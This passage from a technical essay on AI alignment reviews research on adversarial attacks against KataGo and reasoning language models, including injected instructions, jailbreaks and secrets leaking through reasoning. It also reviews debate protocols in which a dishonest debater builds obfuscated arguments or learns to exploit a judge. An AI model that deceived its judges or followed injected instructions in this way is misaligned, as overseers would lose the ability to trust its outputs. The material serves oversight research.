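The second defence alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. After nine rounds, KataGo beat nearly all the earlier attackers but not the newest one. Tseng and colleagues also trained a separate attacker that had never played the intermediate versions. It won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 visits but only 4% when KataGo used 4,096. The same defended program can therefore use search to escape one attack while remaining vulnerable to another. A developer who tested it only against the separate attacker might conclude that search had solved the problem.

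The defended version of KataGo was also weaker than the original, which won 66% of their games when both used 4,096 visits, a difference of about 115 rating points. This alignment tax matters for competition because it appears in games against a rival with the same search budget.

The last defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines small local patterns, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. With enough search, the new program played at the level of top professionals, but the ring attack still beat it. Training the attacker took more compute than training the program, mainly because the program had trained so briefly. Even the original attacker, which had never played against such a network, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the convolutional design did not cause the vulnerability. They thought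 self-play was a more likely cause, since a program that only faces opponents that play like it does may never explore certain positions. They mention that a network combining the two designs, the subject of *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), is more robust but still vulnerable.

They also propose a test of whether search protects a program properly. The test gives the program more search and compares how fast its win rate rises against an attacker with how fast it rises against a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. If the win rate rises much more slowly against the attacker, the program is using the extra search well in ordinary play but badly under attack. All the defended programs failed this test against their strongest attackers.

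Defending against any one fixed attack took little compute. In the alternating scheme, finding the attacks took 18 times as much as learning to resist them. With a faster way of finding attacks, a program might be able to practise against enough of them to become safe in general, but nobody had shown this for Go.

### Language models that reason for longer

Many language models now write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers can adjust how long they do so. This is closer to what Christiano called "thinking longer" than to a tree search, because no outside program proposes and scores the steps. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested whether longer reasoning makes models harder to attack. They used OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, without training either model specifically against the attacks.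 In each test they varied how long the model reasoned and how much effort the attacker made.

Longer reasoning usually helped the model resist attacks when it was clear what counted as a correct response. The tasks included arithmetic problems with misleading text added, and questions that the model had to answer from a web page into which someone had inserted instructions. In many of these tests, the attacker's success rate fell towards zero, although a small amount of extra reasoning sometimes helped the attacker at first. In a separate test, 40 people tried to get o1-preview to break its content rules at five levels of reasoning. They needed about twice as many attempts at the highest level as at the lowest, but the three levels in between hardly differed.

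Longer reasoning helped much less when the rules were ambiguous. If a request is partly educational and partly dangerous, even human judges may disagree about whether the model should answer. Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge, who can apply a clear law better with more time but cannot fix loopholes in the law. Searches for proofs and searches for plans differ in the same way, because the rules for judging a proof are clearer.

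*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in 12 open-source models. The researchers let the models reason for between 100 and 16,000 tokens (short pieces of text). With more tokens, most models became better at ignoring inserted instructions and at keeping secrets, but not at refusing harmful requests.

These results assume that only the final answer matters. When Wu and colleagues looked for secrets and other forbidden content in the reasoning itself, longer reasoning made every type of attack more successful. They give a simple explanation. If each token has at least a probability p of containing something forbidden, the chance that it appears somewhere in L tokens is at least

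1 − (1 − p)ᴸ

With p = 0.01%, this probability is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. Hiding the reasoning from users is only a partial solution, because some models call external tools while they reason. An agent could then send a message or change a file based on a mistaken step before it corrects the mistake.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that the benefit of extra reasoning varies so much between models because reasoning helps more when the parts of an attack resemble the model's training data. Under this hypothesis, models that are already robust gain the most. Experiments on several kinds of models and attacks supported this. It also fits the Go results quite well, since search protected KataGo only when it could reach positions that the network or the rules would evaluate correctly.

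More recent models still have this problem. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, tested nine leading reasoning models in conversations that repeatedly pressed them to change their answers. Most resisted much better than ordinary models, but misleading suggestions worked on all nine. Long reasoning also made the models overconfident, so a defence that relied on their confidence in an answer failed. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) tested a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 against a language model trained as an attacker. Raising the reasoning effort from low to high reduced the attacker's overall success only slightly.

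The last result is much less encouraging than OpenAI's 2025 results, perhaps because the attacker had learned from attacking earlier models in the same family. This would match what happened with KataGo, where search looked like a good defence until an attacker trained against it. But the studies also differ in models and tasks, so we can't attribute the difference to the attacker alone.

Removing the reasoning is not a safe alternative. *Too Fast to Doubt?* (2026) examines models, such as Jev, that save time by choosing actions without reasoning first. It finds that this leaves them vulnerable to false claims on web pages, even when they are accurate and well calibrated on ordinary pages.

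### Planning without a planner

Separate code runs the search in all the game programs above except the bare networks, but the Sokoban agent learned to plan through training alone. Boxes in Sokoban can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a puzzle impossible to solve. The agent's network is recurrent, meaning it carries its internal state from one step to the next and can continue a computation over several steps.

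Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that this internal state contains a plan that predicts the network's moves about 50 steps ahead. The plan becomes longer and better during the first few steps of a puzzle. The agent often begins by walking in circles, which uses a few moves but gives the network more time to compute before the first irreversible push. Training rewarded this habit, although nobody designed the agent to do this.

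Researchers can also give the network extra time directly, by showing it the first position ten times before it moves. This raises the share of puzzles it solves by 4.7%, according to *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025). In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush and colleagues found that the ability to benefit from extra time emerged during training together with the internal plans. The same kind of network rivals agents that have a built-in planner, such as DeepMind's MuZero. At least in Sokoban, then, a developer can use learning alone without giving up planning or much performance.

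Chess networks are more limited because they are not recurrent. BT4 has 15 layers and does the same amount of computation for every move, so it can't look further ahead by taking longer. Even so, Jenner and colleagues found parts of Leela's network that carry information from the squares of later moves back to those of earlier ones. Cruz reports that the way the network looks ahead varies greatly with the position. This may help explain why a tree search still adds several hundred rating points, since the search can do more computation where a position needs it.

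A learning-only alignment method covers the Sokoban agent's planning, but how much the agent plans depends partly on how much time it has when deployed. If developers test it with one step of thought and then deploy it with ten, the deployed agent is a stronger planner than the one they tested.

The leading language models of 2026 raise the same issue on a larger scale. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) attributes the achievements of current models to both training compute, which stores knowledge in the weights, and compute during use, which supports reasoning and exploration. Training develops the ability to reason, and a setting such as GPT-5.6's low, medium or high effort determines how much the model uses it. An adversary built this way is not learning-only in the sense of answering in one pass, though it may have no separate search program.

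Most of these models reason in words, which people can read. Latent reasoning models instead reason in internal numerical states, which are harder to inspect. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* tested eight of them, and all lost most of their accuracy when attackers altered the inputs, so reasoning this way did not make them secure.

### From games to open-ended tasks

Games are good for measuring search because a researcher can remove the search from a program, keep the same network and count the wins. The results show that search can add a great deal of strength to a well-trained network, as Taylor assumed, and that training can recover part of the strength lost when search is removed. Search added over 2,000 points in one Go experiment and about 570 in one chess experiment, but the gain depends on how long the program searches and how good its network is. The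 experiments do not measure how much search would add in other kinds of work.

More search also rarely makes a game program worse, because the program searches using the exact rules of the game. A company planning a new product has only an imperfect model of the market, so a deeper search may find plans that look good only because of the model's errors. None of the game experiments tested whether a planner would mislead human evaluators, because the rules of Go determine who wins.

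Go should be one of the easier tasks to secure against attack. The attacker has few legal moves, the defender is far stronger than any human, and a program that always plays well would automatically be safe. Tseng and colleagues infer that open-ended tasks will probably be harder to secure. Their inference seems reasonable, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs might be unusually vulnerable. A program that learns only from games against itself has narrow experience, while a language model learns from text by millions of people. The attackers in Go could also practise against a frozen copy of the program for as long as they liked. A company that runs an AI service can limit how often a customer attempts an attack, look for suspicious patterns and update the model, though none of this helps once an attacker has a copy of the weights.

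KataGo's weakness was easy to confirm because it lost the games and any amateur could see where it had gone wrong. A flaw in a long-term plan for a power grid might not show for years, and non-experts may be unable to identify the mistake.

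## Debate and what it proves about limited judges

Debate is a training method in which two models argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. It relies on the possibility that a judge who could never find a mistake, say in a plan for a power grid, may still recognise it once an expert points it out. A large search needs an evaluator that its candidates cannot fool, and debate tries to provide one by using a second search to find flaws in the results of the first. If both debaters are copies of one model, whatever makes the model better at finding plans should also make it better at finding flaws in them.

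*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) illustrates the game with the question of where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska, and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. If Alice now drops Alaska and proposes Hawaii, she loses, because she has no answer to Bali. The debate ends when one model has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind.

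The possible statements and replies in a debate form a tree, like the moves in Go. Each debater searches this tree for a statement that the other can't answer, but the judge sees only the path they take. A novice can't tell whether a professional's move is good, but can count the score when two professionals finish a game, and the result is evidence about the moves. AlphaZero already trains this way, with the rules of Go determining the winner. For open-ended questions, debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings but not others.

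### P, NP and PSPACE

Complexity theory sorts questions by how quickly the resources needed to answer them grow with the length of the question, n. "Polynomial" growth means growth like n² or n³. For a question of length 100, n³ is a million, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. Three classes matter most here:

- P contains the questions that a program can answer in polynomial time, such as whether a list is in alphabetical order.
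- NP contains the questions for which every "yes" has a proof that a program can check in polynomial time. It may be very hard to find a staff timetable that satisfies 200 rules, but it is easy to check one.
- PSPACE contains the questions that a program can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is which player wins a board game with a limit on the number of moves, if both play perfectly.

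Computer scientists widely believe that each of these classes is larger than the one before.

Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a program H that runs in polynomial time, and they assume that the debaters can compute anything. If H has to answer a question q alone, it can settle only questions in P. If one model supplies a proof x for H to check, H can settle questions in NP, because the answer is "yes" exactly when

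∃x H(q, x) = 1

where ∃ means "there is". Reinforcement learning from human ratings works like this: people reward answers that they could not have produced but are able to check.

Now let Bob reply to x with a statement y that is meant to make H say "no". Alice wins only if she has an x that survives every reply:

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

where ∀ means "for every". Further rounds add further pairs of symbols, and if the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate settles every question in PSPACE.

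Counting primes shows how a weak judge can settle such a question. Suppose Alice claims there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. She has to divide her total between the two halves of the range, and says there are four below 8 and three from 8 to 15. The first number is right, so Bob disputes the second. Alice then claims one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob disputes the second number again. She claims one in 12–13 and one in 14–15, and Bob disputes the one in 14–15. When Alice says 15 is the prime, the judge only has to notice that 15 is 3 × 5. For the primes below 2¹⁰⁰, the debate takes 100 rounds, while the fastest counting method that Irving and colleagues cite needs around 10¹⁵ steps.

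Halving works for any computation with limited memory. A program with S bits of memory has at most 2^S memory states, so it either finishes within 2^S steps or repeats itself forever. Suppose Alice claims that such a program ends by printing "yes". She states what the memory contains halfway through, and Bob picks the half he thinks is wrong. If her claim is true, she can give the true midpoint, and both halves are correct. If it is false, at least one half is wrong whatever midpoint she gives, and Bob picks that one. After S rounds of this, they reach a single step, which the judge can check.

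Debate cannot solve problems outside PSPACE, because a program could determine the winner by trying every possible debate in turn, storing only the one it is currently exploring.

The result bears on Taylor's objection because perfect play in a game of limited length is a planning problem that lies in PSPACE. In theory, then, a weak judge can give the right training signal even to a very strong planner, and only the models' own abilities limit what they learn. Debate also doesn't require a particular internal design, so developers could use whatever design their rivals use. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect machine learning to solve all of PSPACE.

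The judge also needs to read very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts the bits of a debate that the judge must read. Suppose the answer depends on a circuit of about a million (2²⁰) logic gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob points to one he says is wrong. The judge reads the 20 bits that identify the gate, then its output and two inputs, for a total of 23 bits. In general, a circuit of size s requires at most log₂(s) + 3 bits, and any question that debate can settle efficiently requires a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the input. The judge's time is therefore not the main obstacle. But these results, too, assume debaters with unlimited computing power, and Bob has to know which of the million gates is wrong.

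### A tree of questions or one path through it

Iterated amplification also breaks a hard question into easier ones, but its answer depends on all of them. Hubinger (2020) writes in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* that, with perfect training, the imitation version would converge to an enormous tree of humans who consult one another. Christiano calls this tree HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". In a debate over the same tree, Bob picks one subquestion at each level, and the judge decides only the last one.

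Amplification doesn't run the whole tree during training either, but a single wrong answer far down can spoil the result at the top. The basic scheme doesn't reward a model for finding that error, whereas debate rewards Bob for finding it. But debate relies on Bob's knowledge, because the judge can learn about the rest of the tree from one path only if Bob would have led the debate to any flaw.

The methods also differ in who splits up the task. In amplification, the human does, which may lose skills that nobody can put into words. In debate, Alice could translate a French sentence as a whole and break up the translation only when Bob disputes it. Bob might claim that Alice has confused two meanings of a word, and the judge could look them up in a dictionary. This helps with flaws that Bob can explain, but it does little for a sentence that merely sounds wrong to a native speaker.

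Hubinger's *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020) compares several methods in the same terms as the debate result. A proposal reaches a class if the human has some polynomial-time strategy under which every optimal model answers all the questions in that class correctly. The results are lower bounds, so a proposal may turn out to be more powerful than its place in the list suggests. A follow-up post, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, moved amplification up a level:

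| Class | Questions it contains | Proposals that reach it |
|---|---|---|
| P | Answerable in polynomial time | Imitating a human |
| PSPACE | Answerable with polynomial memory | Debate |
| EXP | Answerable in exponential time | Amplification by imitation or by reward; recursive reward modelling, in which AI assistants help people give rewards; market making, in which one model predicts the human's verdict and another tries to change the prediction |
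| NEXP | "Yes" has a proof that a program can check in exponential time | Debate with cross-examination |
| R | Answerable by some program, given unlimited time and memory | Amplification and market making with pointers to texts of any length |

Amplification reaches EXP because a short question can be about a very late stage of a computation. A human can answer "What is in memory cell j after 2¹⁰⁰ steps?" from a few answers about the previous step, and a perfect model would have learned all of those answers. A debate can't follow the chain back through 2¹⁰⁰ steps, and Alice can't use the halving method if the memory is too large for her to describe. Cross-examination solves this by letting the judge question separate copies of a debater that can't coordinate with each other, which commits Alice to an argument that may be far too long to write out.

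The table doesn't show that amplification is more competitive than debate, because a higher class partly reflects how much the proof assumes about the models. One commenter on Hubinger's post pointed out that physical machines presumably can't solve problems outside P, so no real model would be optimal in these schemes. Safety arguments that assume optimal models would then not apply to the models people build. Another commenter replied that the classes were only an analogy for human abilities. People can solve small puzzles of a kind that is hard in general, but they can't multiply a trillion numbers, even though that problem is in P.

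### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes and Christiano studied how debate works when the debaters have limited abilities by having people debate physics problems. *Debate update* (2020) reports that a dishonest debater could often build an obfuscated argument, a false argument whose flaw neither debater can find with reasonable effort. Both debaters may know that the conclusion is false, but the honest debater can't win by saying that there must be a mistake somewhere.

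Their example is RSA-2048, a number of 617 digits whose prime factors nobody has published. A quick test shows that the number has factors without finding them. Suppose Alice nevertheless claims that it has none. Any number with factors has one no larger than its square root, so she divides the range up to the square root into 1,000 intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of these claims is false, but Bob can't tell which without making major progress toward factoring the number, so he can only guess. When he picks an interval, Alice divides it into another 1,000. After three rounds, the chance that Bob's interval contains a factor is one in a billion, and the interval is still far too large to search.

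The opposite case looks much the same to the judge. An honest debater may give a long, correct proof that the quick test works, and a dishonest one may insist that some step is wrong without saying which. In both cases, one debater defends a long argument, the other says it contains an error, and nearly every step the judge checks is right.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool anyone for long, since the honest debater could explain that factoring is known to be hard. But they describe a method that works for ordinary claims. To defend a false claim F, Alice picks a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and argues for both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, depending on whether A is true. She then splits each of them the same way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 steps, one of which is false, and neither debater has any idea which.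 As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a debater could build such an argument for every physics question they had studied.

The judge can't just distrust long arguments, because honest ones can be long too. Two honest arguments that were written out already had about 30 claims with less than half of the argument tree expanded, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater. If an argument has 60 steps and the judge is independently 99% sure of each, the chance that all of them are right is only 55%.

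Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if checking steps at random would find a flaw, so the argument must be either small or robust enough to survive a few errors. In complexity terms, debaters limited to polynomial time can justify only conclusions in MA, which is NP with a checker that may also use random numbers, so debate loses most of the advantage it seemed to have over a plain written proof.

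Amplification has the same weakness. A reply under the post explains that a question can be split into subquestions that the model can't answer. The resulting answer is wrong, but nobody can tell without unpacking the entire tree of subquestions.

Training by debate makes it harder to compete with a rival whose system relies on intuition, because the developer can reward the model for using what it knows only when it finds an argument that the judge can follow. An experienced engineer may have good reason to be 90% sure that a design will fail, but be unable to give an argument that a layperson could check step by step. A trained model may know many things in this way, and a rival can let its model act on them.

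### Writing out the whole argument

One repair is to exclude arguments too large to write down. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) requires Alice to write out every step of her argument. Bob points to a step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The false claim about RSA-2048 now fails because Alice would have to write out a check of more possible factors than there are atoms in the universe.

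If a task takes T steps to solve, an honest debater needs at most time proportional to T log T, and wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, because every step is written out. If the judgments never vary, the judge decides only one step, however long the argument is. A developer could train a model to write 500-page contracts while paying people to read only a few sentences of each.

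For this, the debaters must be able to produce a complete argument that people could check if they had enough time, and to predict accurately how people would judge each step. A model that writes code would have to document how and why every part of its code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. Debate can't draw out knowledge that a model is unable to turn into such an argument.

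The extra computation is modest but not negligible. Log₂ T is 20 for a million steps and 40 for a trillion, so if the honest debater needs all of this time, the overhead grows slightly faster than the computation the task itself requires. Strictly speaking, that fails Christiano's test for a competitive method, though most of the overhead might come during training. Irving and colleagues would run no debate once the model is in use, while Brown-Cohen and colleagues keep Bob running and trust Alice's answer unless he objects.

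The protocol also has a version for judgments that vary from person to person. Suppose Alice reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn and leaves out one study because she estimates that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in its method. If Bob objects, the judge asks a sample of people about that study, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%.

This version works only if small errors in the estimates can't add up to a large error in the conclusion. It can help find the average of 1,000 yes-or-no answers, which hardly changes when a few of them do, but not whether the number of "yes" answers is odd or even, which a single answer can change. The number of human judgments needed doesn't depend on the length of the argument, but it grows with K², where K measures how strongly the conclusion can react to errors in the estimates. With the constants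 in the published protocol, about 20 million judgments are needed when K is 1. Proofs of this kind rarely try to keep such constants small, so a practical version would probably need far fewer.

### Estimating where the flaw might be

Prover-estimator debate, first published in 2025, again allows arguments that nobody writes out in full, and Bob no longer has to find the flaw. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), Alice, the prover, splits her claim into sub-claims, and Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a sub-claim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. Only if she gets the direction right does she earn a reward, which depends on how far off he was.

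Suppose Alice makes her false claim about RSA-2048 using ten intervals. Bob says her conclusion is wrong and gives each interval a 10% chance of containing a factor. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she will probably pick an interval without one, where Bob's estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If she splits that interval into ten, his next estimates will be off by about one point. Her rewards shrink towards zero, and Bob wins because neither of them can find the flaw.

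However, Bob could use the same approach against an honest Alice, by casting a little doubt on every part of a correct argument. The protocol therefore requires her argument to be stable. If each sub-claim changes from true to false, or the reverse, with a probability of at most ε, the conclusion may change with a probability of at most

ρε

where ρ is a fixed number that should be small. An honest Alice whose only argument is unstable will lose on average. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the error is on the safe side: the judge rejects some true claims but doesn't accept false ones. The 2025 version defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error and corrected it, and the version of July 2026 includes their correction.

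Alice must also be able to answer every sub-claim in her own argument, and the judge must be right about the last one. Bob needs more computing power than Alice, but not vastly more if there are few sub-claims in each round. The bound on his computation contains the factor

q · 2^(3q)

where q is the number of sub-claims. This factor is 128 when q is 2 and about ten billion when q is 10.

The guarantee also requires that, on almost every question, Alice has a stable argument that she can answer in full. If ρ is 4, there are three rounds, and a developer wants her to be right at least 95% of the time, the theorem allows exceptions on only about one question in 25,600. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists by constructing him from the true answers. Developers don't have those answers, so they would have to hope that training finds a similar strategy.

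### Ruling out fragile arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. If Bob then shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to small errors, she loses at once. Otherwise he picks a sub-claim at random, using probabilities that depend on the structure of the argument, and the debate continues with that one.

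Suppose everyone in a debate agrees to accept a statistical method if most of the 99 published papers on it are sound and support it. Alice claims that 66 of them do. If there is in fact no such majority, at most 49 papers qualify, so at least 17 of her 66 sub-claims are false. Even if only 17 are false and Bob doesn't know which, he has about a one in four chance of exposing a false one by checking one of the 66 papers at random, and about a 96% chance if he checks ten different ones.

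Now suppose Alice says that 50 of the 99 papers support the method. A single false sub-claim would be enough to overturn the majority, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. The protocol doesn't make him do this, because Alice loses for relying on such a narrow margin. The margin makes a large difference:

| Papers that Alice says support the method | Fewest that must be false if the majority does not | Chance that one random check finds a false one |
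|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2% |
| 55 | 6 | 11% |
| 66 | 17 | 26% |
| 80 | 31 | 39% |
| 99 | 50 | 51% |

To extend this beyond majority votes, Li, Xun and colleagues use a quantity called fractional block sensitivity. A set B of sub-claims is a sensitive block if changing all the answers in B would change the conclusion. Bob gives each sub-claim i a weight tᵢ that is zero or more, so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. The sensitivity ρ is the smallest total that achieves this:

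ρ = min Σ tᵢ

Bob then picks each sub-claim with probability tᵢ/ρ. If Alice's conclusion is false, her false sub-claims form a sensitive block, because correcting them would change the conclusion. Their weights add up to at least 1, so Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ.

In the example with 66 papers, any 17 form a sensitive block, so each paper gets a weight of 1/17 and ρ is 66/17, or about 4. If a conclusion requires every sub-claim to be true, each sub-claim is a sensitive block by itself and needs a weight of 1. With 99 sub-claims, ρ is 99, and Bob can do no better than pick one at random.

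Whether a particular paper is sound may itself be a complicated question, which Alice has to split up again. Suppose there are three levels, each with 99 sub-claims and a sensitivity of 4. The chance of following a false claim all the way down is at least 1 in 4³, or 1 in 64. About 190 debates would therefore give Bob a 95% chance of catching Alice at least once, even though the full tree has 99³ = 970,299 questions at the bottom. The number of debates needed still grows exponentially with depth, and with ten levels it scales as 4¹⁰, or about a million.

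Bob only has to understand how the argument fits together. Alice needs an argument with low sensitivity at every level, and she must be able to answer all the sub-claims she states, 297 in each three-level debate. Both sides have to agree in advance on how the answers combine, and the judge has to decide the final question correctly.

### Dominant strategies and Stackelberg guarantees

Li, Xun and colleagues also prove a stronger guarantee, that honesty is a dominant strategy in their protocol, meaning it is the best choice whatever the other player does. An honest Alice always wins if she has a suitable argument. If Alice lies, Bob can follow one fixed strategy that catches her with at least the stated probability, however she lies.

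Prover-estimator debate has only a Stackelberg guarantee. In a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a strategy, and the other sees it and chooses the best reply. This guarantee is much weaker than having a dominant strategy, which is best whatever the opponent does. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, every move has a winning reply, but no reply beats every move. Similarly, for each dishonest Alice there is a Bob who defeats her, but a different Alice may require a different Bob. If Alice keeps changing during training, Bob has to keep adapting. Li, Xun and colleagues therefore expect a dominant strategy to be much easier to train, though no theorem shows that debaters will learn it.

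Their guarantee also holds for each individual question, while the prover-estimator guarantee holds on average over the training questions. A model that answers 95% of questions correctly may be good enough for ordinary customers, but an attacker who can choose the question will look for one among the other 5%.

### The limit for black-box judgment

Li, Xun and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgment as a black box, meaning that it can put questions to people and use their answers but can't examine how they reach them. If the best way of splitting up a claim has a sensitivity of at least ρ at each of d levels, any protocol that finds the right answer with probability 1 − e needs at least

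(1 − 2e) ρᵈ

judgments. For the three-level example and a protocol that is right 90% of the time, this is at least 52. The proof assumes that all the questions at the bottom of the tree are different. It allows an honest Bob who sees the whole tree, and counts the judgments he predicts for himself together with those that the judge makes. A protocol can shift work from the judge to Bob, as doubly-efficient debate does when it asks the judge about only one step, but then a debater has to work through all 970,299 questions.

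Black-box judgment is also why debate uses two debaters. A theorem shows that one untrusted model can convince a polynomial-time checker of the correct answer to any question in PSPACE, but its proof rewrites the question as equations and evaluates them at points that have no meaning in the original problem. Unlike a program, a person's judgment can't be rewritten this way.

If arguments have to be robust anyway, though, a second debater may be unnecessary. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate needs two equally able models, one of which tells the truth, and that these conditions may not hold in practice. They prove that one model is enough when the conclusion stays the same even if a small fraction ε of the human answers is wrong. The model commits to all the answers, and the judge checks a random sample of them. Their most efficient protocol for this case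 needs a number of checks proportional to 1/ε, which is 100 if ε is 1%, but it is secure only against a model with limited computing power. The whole procedure for reaching the conclusion also has to be fixed at the start, whereas debaters can build their arguments as they go.

Debate is therefore more useful for weighing evidence than for defending a chain of reasoning. A mathematical proof fails if one step is wrong, so its sensitivity is as high as its number of steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest in the prover-estimator paper that debaters could write the mathematical parts of an argument in Lean, where a program checks every step, and debate only the rest.

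Many plans are structured like proofs, but no program can check them. A plan with 20 steps that must all work has a sensitivity of 20, and if each step depends on 20 further conditions, the work required scales as 400. Bob can avoid this work if he can find the weak step himself, as a strong Go player often can. Otherwise, Alice has to add backups and safety margins until the plan can survive a few failures, which makes it slower or more expensive. A rival who doesn't need to convince a judge can carry out the fragile plan unchanged. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions have no justification small or robust enough for a judge to verify in this way.

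## Whether debaters can learn to play well

The proofs about debate show that an honest debater can win under certain conditions, but not that training will produce such a debater. AlphaGo Zero trained with the exact rules of Go, whereas debaters must learn from the judge's verdicts which arguments it accepts. They may learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses instead of arguing for the truth, in which case debate would itself be a source of harmful optimisation.

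### Learning from verdicts alone

Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, treat debate as an online learning problem, in which questions arrive one at a time and the learner improves as it goes. Each round has three steps:

1. A question arrives, and Alice proposes "yes" or "no".
2. Alice and Bob take turns to give arguments.
3. The judge applies a fixed rule to the question and the arguments, and announces "yes" or "no".

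The debaters know a set of rules that includes the one the judge uses, but they don't know which one it is. They see the verdicts but never the correct answers. For every question, Alice has arguments that lead the judge to the correct answer whatever Bob replies, and she has none that do the same for the wrong answer. But the verdict can be wrong if either debater argues badly. The debaters' score is M(T), the number of wrong answers Alice proposes in T rounds.

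Lechner and colleagues focus on learning because they expect AI systems to surpass people mainly through what they have learned rather than greater computing power.

### Opponents and partners

It seems natural to train the debaters as opponents, but Lechner and colleagues construct a case in which opponents may never learn what partners learn after one mistake. It has two kinds of question:

- One special question keeps coming back. The judge always announces its correct answer, whatever the debaters say.
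- There is also an endless supply of ordinary questions, to which the correct answer is always "no". Alice has two possible arguments for each. One secures the verdict "no", but if she picks the other, Bob can get the judge to say "yes". Nothing about the question reveals which argument works.

Partners answer "no" to every ordinary question, even when the verdict goes against them. They learn the answer to the special question from the first verdict on it, so they make at most one mistake.

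Opponents may do much worse. Suppose each debater tries to minimise its regret, the number of debates it loses but could have won, in the worst possible series of questions. For Alice, the worst series is one of ordinary questions that she has never seen. She has to guess which argument works, so she loses half the debates on average, however clever she is. Any strategy that never loses more than half on average therefore counts as optimal, including one that tosses a coin whenever the special question comes up. If that question comes up 1,000 times, Alice gives about 500 wrong answers with that strategy, even though the first verdict revealed the right one.

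Lechner and colleagues describe learning in such cases as impossible for adversarial debaters, but their proof shows only that the competitive objective allows Alice to ignore what she has seen. An Alice who remembers the verdict on the special question has the same worst-case regret as one who ignores it, and she makes at most one mistake on that question. Reinforcement learning usually rewards good average results, which would probably be enough to teach her to remember.

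Bob's objective matters too. In a second example with only one question, Alice again has one argument that ensures the correct verdict, but if she uses the other, the judge adopts whatever answer Bob names. Earlier work scored Bob by how many debates he loses in the worst case. In that case, Alice already has the good argument and beats him every time, so all his strategies score equally well, even agreeing with her. But a quarter of the time, Alice starts with the wrong answer and the weak argument. If Bob agrees, she wins and has no reason to change, so over 1,000 rounds the pair gives at least 250 wrong answers on average.

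Regret fixes this, because it charges Bob only for debates that he could have won. He then has to oppose Alice every time, and she makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average before she settles on the right answer. In general,

M(T) ≤ R_A(T) + R_B(T)

where R_A and R_B are the two debaters' regrets. Alice's answer is always correct in the rounds that Bob could not have won, and in every other round one of them has a loss that counts as regret.

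### Judges who err

These results assume that every verdict follows the judge's rule, which no human judge could guarantee. Let d be the lowest limit on mistakes that cooperating debaters can guarantee when no verdict is faulty. Lechner and colleagues prove that k faulty verdicts can force on the order of d·k mistakes.

Their example has one question and 4d possible arguments. Either the correct answer is "no" and the judge always says "no", or the correct answer is "yes" and exactly one argument gets the judge to say so. The debaters can try two arguments per round, so they need 2d rounds to try them all. During those rounds, they alternate between "yes" and "no", so they make d mistakes.

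Now suppose the judge wrongly says "no" the first k times that the debaters use the decisive argument. They then have to try each of the 4d arguments more than k times before they can rule it out. With d = 10 and k = 100, the proof implies about 1,000 wrong answers in 4,000 rounds, or about a quarter, although at most 2.5% of the verdicts are faulty.

Ordinary online learning copes with errors much better. There, the learner sees the correct answer after each question, apart from k false ones, and the best algorithms make at most

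k + O(√(kL) + L)

mistakes, where L is the number they would need without errors. With L = 10 and k = 100, this is about 142 if we ignore the constants that the O hides. Over a long series, the learner's error rate falls to the rate of false answers. The difference is that a revealed answer tests every hypothesis about that question at once, while a verdict tests only the arguments that the debaters used, here two out of 40.

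Cooperating debaters can limit the damage from faulty verdicts by running 4k copies of a learning algorithm and proposing the majority's answer. Each verdict goes to only one copy, so k faulty verdicts affect at most a quarter of the copies. The expected number of mistakes is then at most 16·k·d.

Real judges will rarely err at the worst possible moments. If the judge in the example erred at random in 2.5% of rounds, the decisive argument would usually work the first time. But a judge with a fixed prejudice against one kind of argument errs exactly when the debaters try it, as in the proof.

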